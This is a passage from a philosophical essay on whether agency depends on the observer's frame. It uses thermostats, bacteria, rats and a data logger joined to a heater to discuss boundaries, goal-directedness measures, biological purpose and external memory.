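Once an observer has fixed a frame, the question of whether a system is an agent can have a right answer. Their argument therefore doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, and they don't say that it does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof, so they don't yet have an equivalent of the physicist's rule for converting between frames.

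### Objective features and useful frames

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This is a good objection to the view that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent, but not to the view that agency must be measured relative to a frame. Such a measurement can still be objective, just as a train's speed relative to the track depends on the train and the track, not on anyone's opinion.

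Their own classification also depends on where the boundary is drawn. They assign a system to the highest class of information processing it contains, so even a simple thermostat falls into their adaptive class if the boundary includes a householder who learns. They acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy where one information-processing system operates inside another, as they say happens in all living things.

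One could reply that organisms draw their own boundaries. Abel and colleagues suggest that a boundary could be a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates inside from outside. Once we know their values, learning more about the outside gives us no further information about the inside. López-Díaz and Gershenson regard such blankets as redescriptions, which become meaningful only after an organism's self-maintenance has settled what belongs to it. This account works well for a bacterium, which makes its own membrane whether or not anyone observes it, but it doesn't settle where a thermostat's boundary lies.

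Abel and colleagues also mention choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows how this could work for goals, since it scores a goal by how much better than chance the goal predicts a system's choices. Suppose a room starts out cold half the time and comfortable half the time. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a comfortable room too hot, and without heating the room stays as it is. The scores below are in bits per choice, with a maximum of 1.

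| Goal the observer attributes | Working thermostat | Thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| None, since every outcome is worth zero | 0 | 0 |
| A comfortable room | 1 | 0 |
| As warm a room as possible | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping the heater on | 0 | 1 |

Both devices score zero for the zero reward function, because it gives no reason to expect one choice over another. In general, a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. This answers the zero-reward argument, but the stuck thermostat still gets the maximum score for two goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does, and suggests leaving a system's own actions out of its possible goals. That change would remove the last row of the table but not the row above it.

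The paper also suggests that intervening on a system might separate true goals from spurious ones. But if the intervention is to rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the test doesn't separate the two thermostats, because the working one fails as well as the stuck one. One could instead say that "always on" is simple enough to explain the stuck thermostat without a goal, but then the choice of frame depends on simplicity as well as prediction.

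McGregor and colleagues allow that several sets of goals and beliefs can fit one system, and they leave the choice among them open. They count this as a strength of their approach because they see taking the intentional stance as itself optional.

### Could biologists do without agents?

Biologists have a similar debate about whether organisms really have purposes. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, divide it into two questions. One is whether explanations that mention an organism's purposes refer to something in the world. The other is whether biologists could replace such explanations without losing any explanatory power.

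Desmond and Huneman use the name Neo-Fisherian, after the geneticist Ronald Fisher, for the view that talk of purposes is a replaceable shorthand, mainly for natural selection. The Neo-Aristotelian view is that purposes are real and biologists can't do without them. Desmond and Huneman prefer a Kantian view, that biologists can't do without purposes but shouldn't count them as part of the world in the way they count mass or acceleration.

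A bacterium following a sugar gradient is a good example of behaviour that can be explained without mentioning a purpose. A biologist can replace the statement that it swims towards sugar to get food with a description of the mechanism that lengthens its runs when the concentration rises. She can then add that ancestors with this mechanism found more food and left more descendants.

Behaviour that succeeds in new conditions is harder to explain by selection. If selection shaped an organism for one environment, it seems a lucky coincidence when the organism does something new that works in a very different one. The success is no longer a coincidence if the organism adjusted its behaviour to reach a goal. A defender of selection can reply that selection favoured flexibility itself, and that the two environments are alike in the respects that matter for selection. Desmond and Huneman think this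 reply raises the large unsolved problem of how to tell selective environments apart. They conclude only that nobody has yet shown that biology can do without agency.

Both sides have a point about the rat. None of its ancestors had to press a lever in a box, but selection could have favoured a general tendency to repeat whatever brings food. Even so, we can't explain why this rat presses this lever without mentioning that pressing it has brought the rat food.

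The Kantian view comes from Kant's example of a regular hexagon drawn in sand. Wind and water could have produced it, but the laws of nature make that figure no more likely than countless others, so anyone who finds it will suppose that someone had a hexagon in mind. In the same way, a bird's hollow bones, wings and tail seem to fit together by chance until we say that they are for flying. Desmond and Huneman argue that any finite reasoner, even one as powerful as the largest supercomputer, would have to think of organisms in terms of purposes.

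If they are right, a frame can depend on the observer without being arbitrary, because observers have no alternative to it. But this argument relies on Kant's theory of reason, and biologists can now explain the bird's anatomy by natural selection, an explanation Kant did not have.

Desmond and Huneman dismiss the remaining combination, that agency is real but replaceable, because they think we should drop any concept we don't need. This seems too quick. A physicist can refer to the average energy of the air's molecules instead of its temperature, but the air still has a temperature. Similarly, a bacterium could still be an agent even if we replaced every mention of its purposes.

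Some of the disagreement is about what the word "agency" means. In a 2024 review of essays on agency in nature, Moss discusses Samir Okasha, who wants a concept of agency that captures what is distinctive about organisms, and Andrew Pickering, who starts by assuming that all of nature is a "dance of agency". Moss suspects that Okasha's approach is circular because it assumes that agency belongs to organisms. Pickering's starting point also settles the question in advance, in the opposite direction. Two people with these starting points could agree on a system's boundary and variables and still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

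### Verdicts that survive a change of frame

Another response to frame-dependence is to look for conclusions that hold in every reasonable frame. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) provides a model for this. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before using it. One can count this step as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program behaves the same either way. A given policy's average score also stays the same, but the best possible policy may change.

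A thermostat whose sensor rounds to the nearest degree shows why. The sensor reports 20 at both 19.6 °C and 20.4 °C. If we draw the boundary with the sensor outside, even the best rule has to treat these two temperatures alike. If the sensor is inside, a better rule is possible, one that heats at 19.6 °C but not at 20.4 °C. The existing thermostat keeps the room equally warm whichever boundary we choose.

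This approach gives firm answers about whether some systems adapt. The rat adapts whether we require a change of output or a change of rule, and the broken thermostat adapts on neither standard. The working thermostat changes its output but not its rule, so we have to specify the standard when we say whether it adapts. It is difficult to say which frames are reasonable, but we could at least exclude those that omit known causes or attribute goals that don't help predict what the system does.

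### A logger joined to a heater

Whether a recorder is part of an agent sometimes depends only on where we draw the system's boundary. The device that used old readings to heat a room before it cooled could be built as a data logger and a separate controller that reads the logger's file every hour but stores nothing itself.

| Boundary | What the system takes in | What it puts out | What the file is |
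|---|---|---|---|
| Logger alone | Temperatures | A longer file | Its output |
| Controller alone | The file | Signals to the heater | Its input |
| Logger and controller | Temperatures | Signals to the heater | Its memory |

The logger works the same way in all three cases. If the boundary encloses only the logger, the system is a recording device, although its file now affects its later readings through the heater. If the boundary encloses only the controller, the system is reactive, like the forager that read a chalk mark on the wall. If it encloses both, the system's stored record of the past guides what it does. Anyone who requires an agent to have internal memory must therefore exclude the controller alone, but could accept the pair.

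*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a system relies on records outside its boundary. Its example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. The amount of memory such a record replaces is the extra internal capacity the system needs to do equally well when the record is removed. Without the file, our controller would need to store something like 24 hourly averages.

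The experiments tested this on simple programs that learned to find a goal in a grid of 169 squares. A program with 16 adjustable numbers for each action earned more reward when the shortest path was visible than one with 64 and no visible path. In another experiment, each program left a fading trail as it moved, and a program with 256 numbers and a trail did at least as well as a larger program without one. Landmarks also helped some programs, although they recorded nothing the programs had done. The test therefore detects useful surroundings in general, not just memory. The logger's file is a clearer case of memory because it records what happened in the room.

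We can't use prediction to decide whether to draw the boundary around the controller alone or around the logger and controller together. An observer who treats the file as the controller's input and one who treats it as the pair's memory will make the same prediction about when the heater comes on. The two conventions seem equally good, and the choice between them doesn't affect anything that happens in the room.

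The connection between the two devices, however, does not depend on where we draw the boundary. If someone unplugs the cable, the file no longer affects the heater. Even with the cable connected, the logger is at most part of an agent, in the way that a rat's eye is part of a rat.
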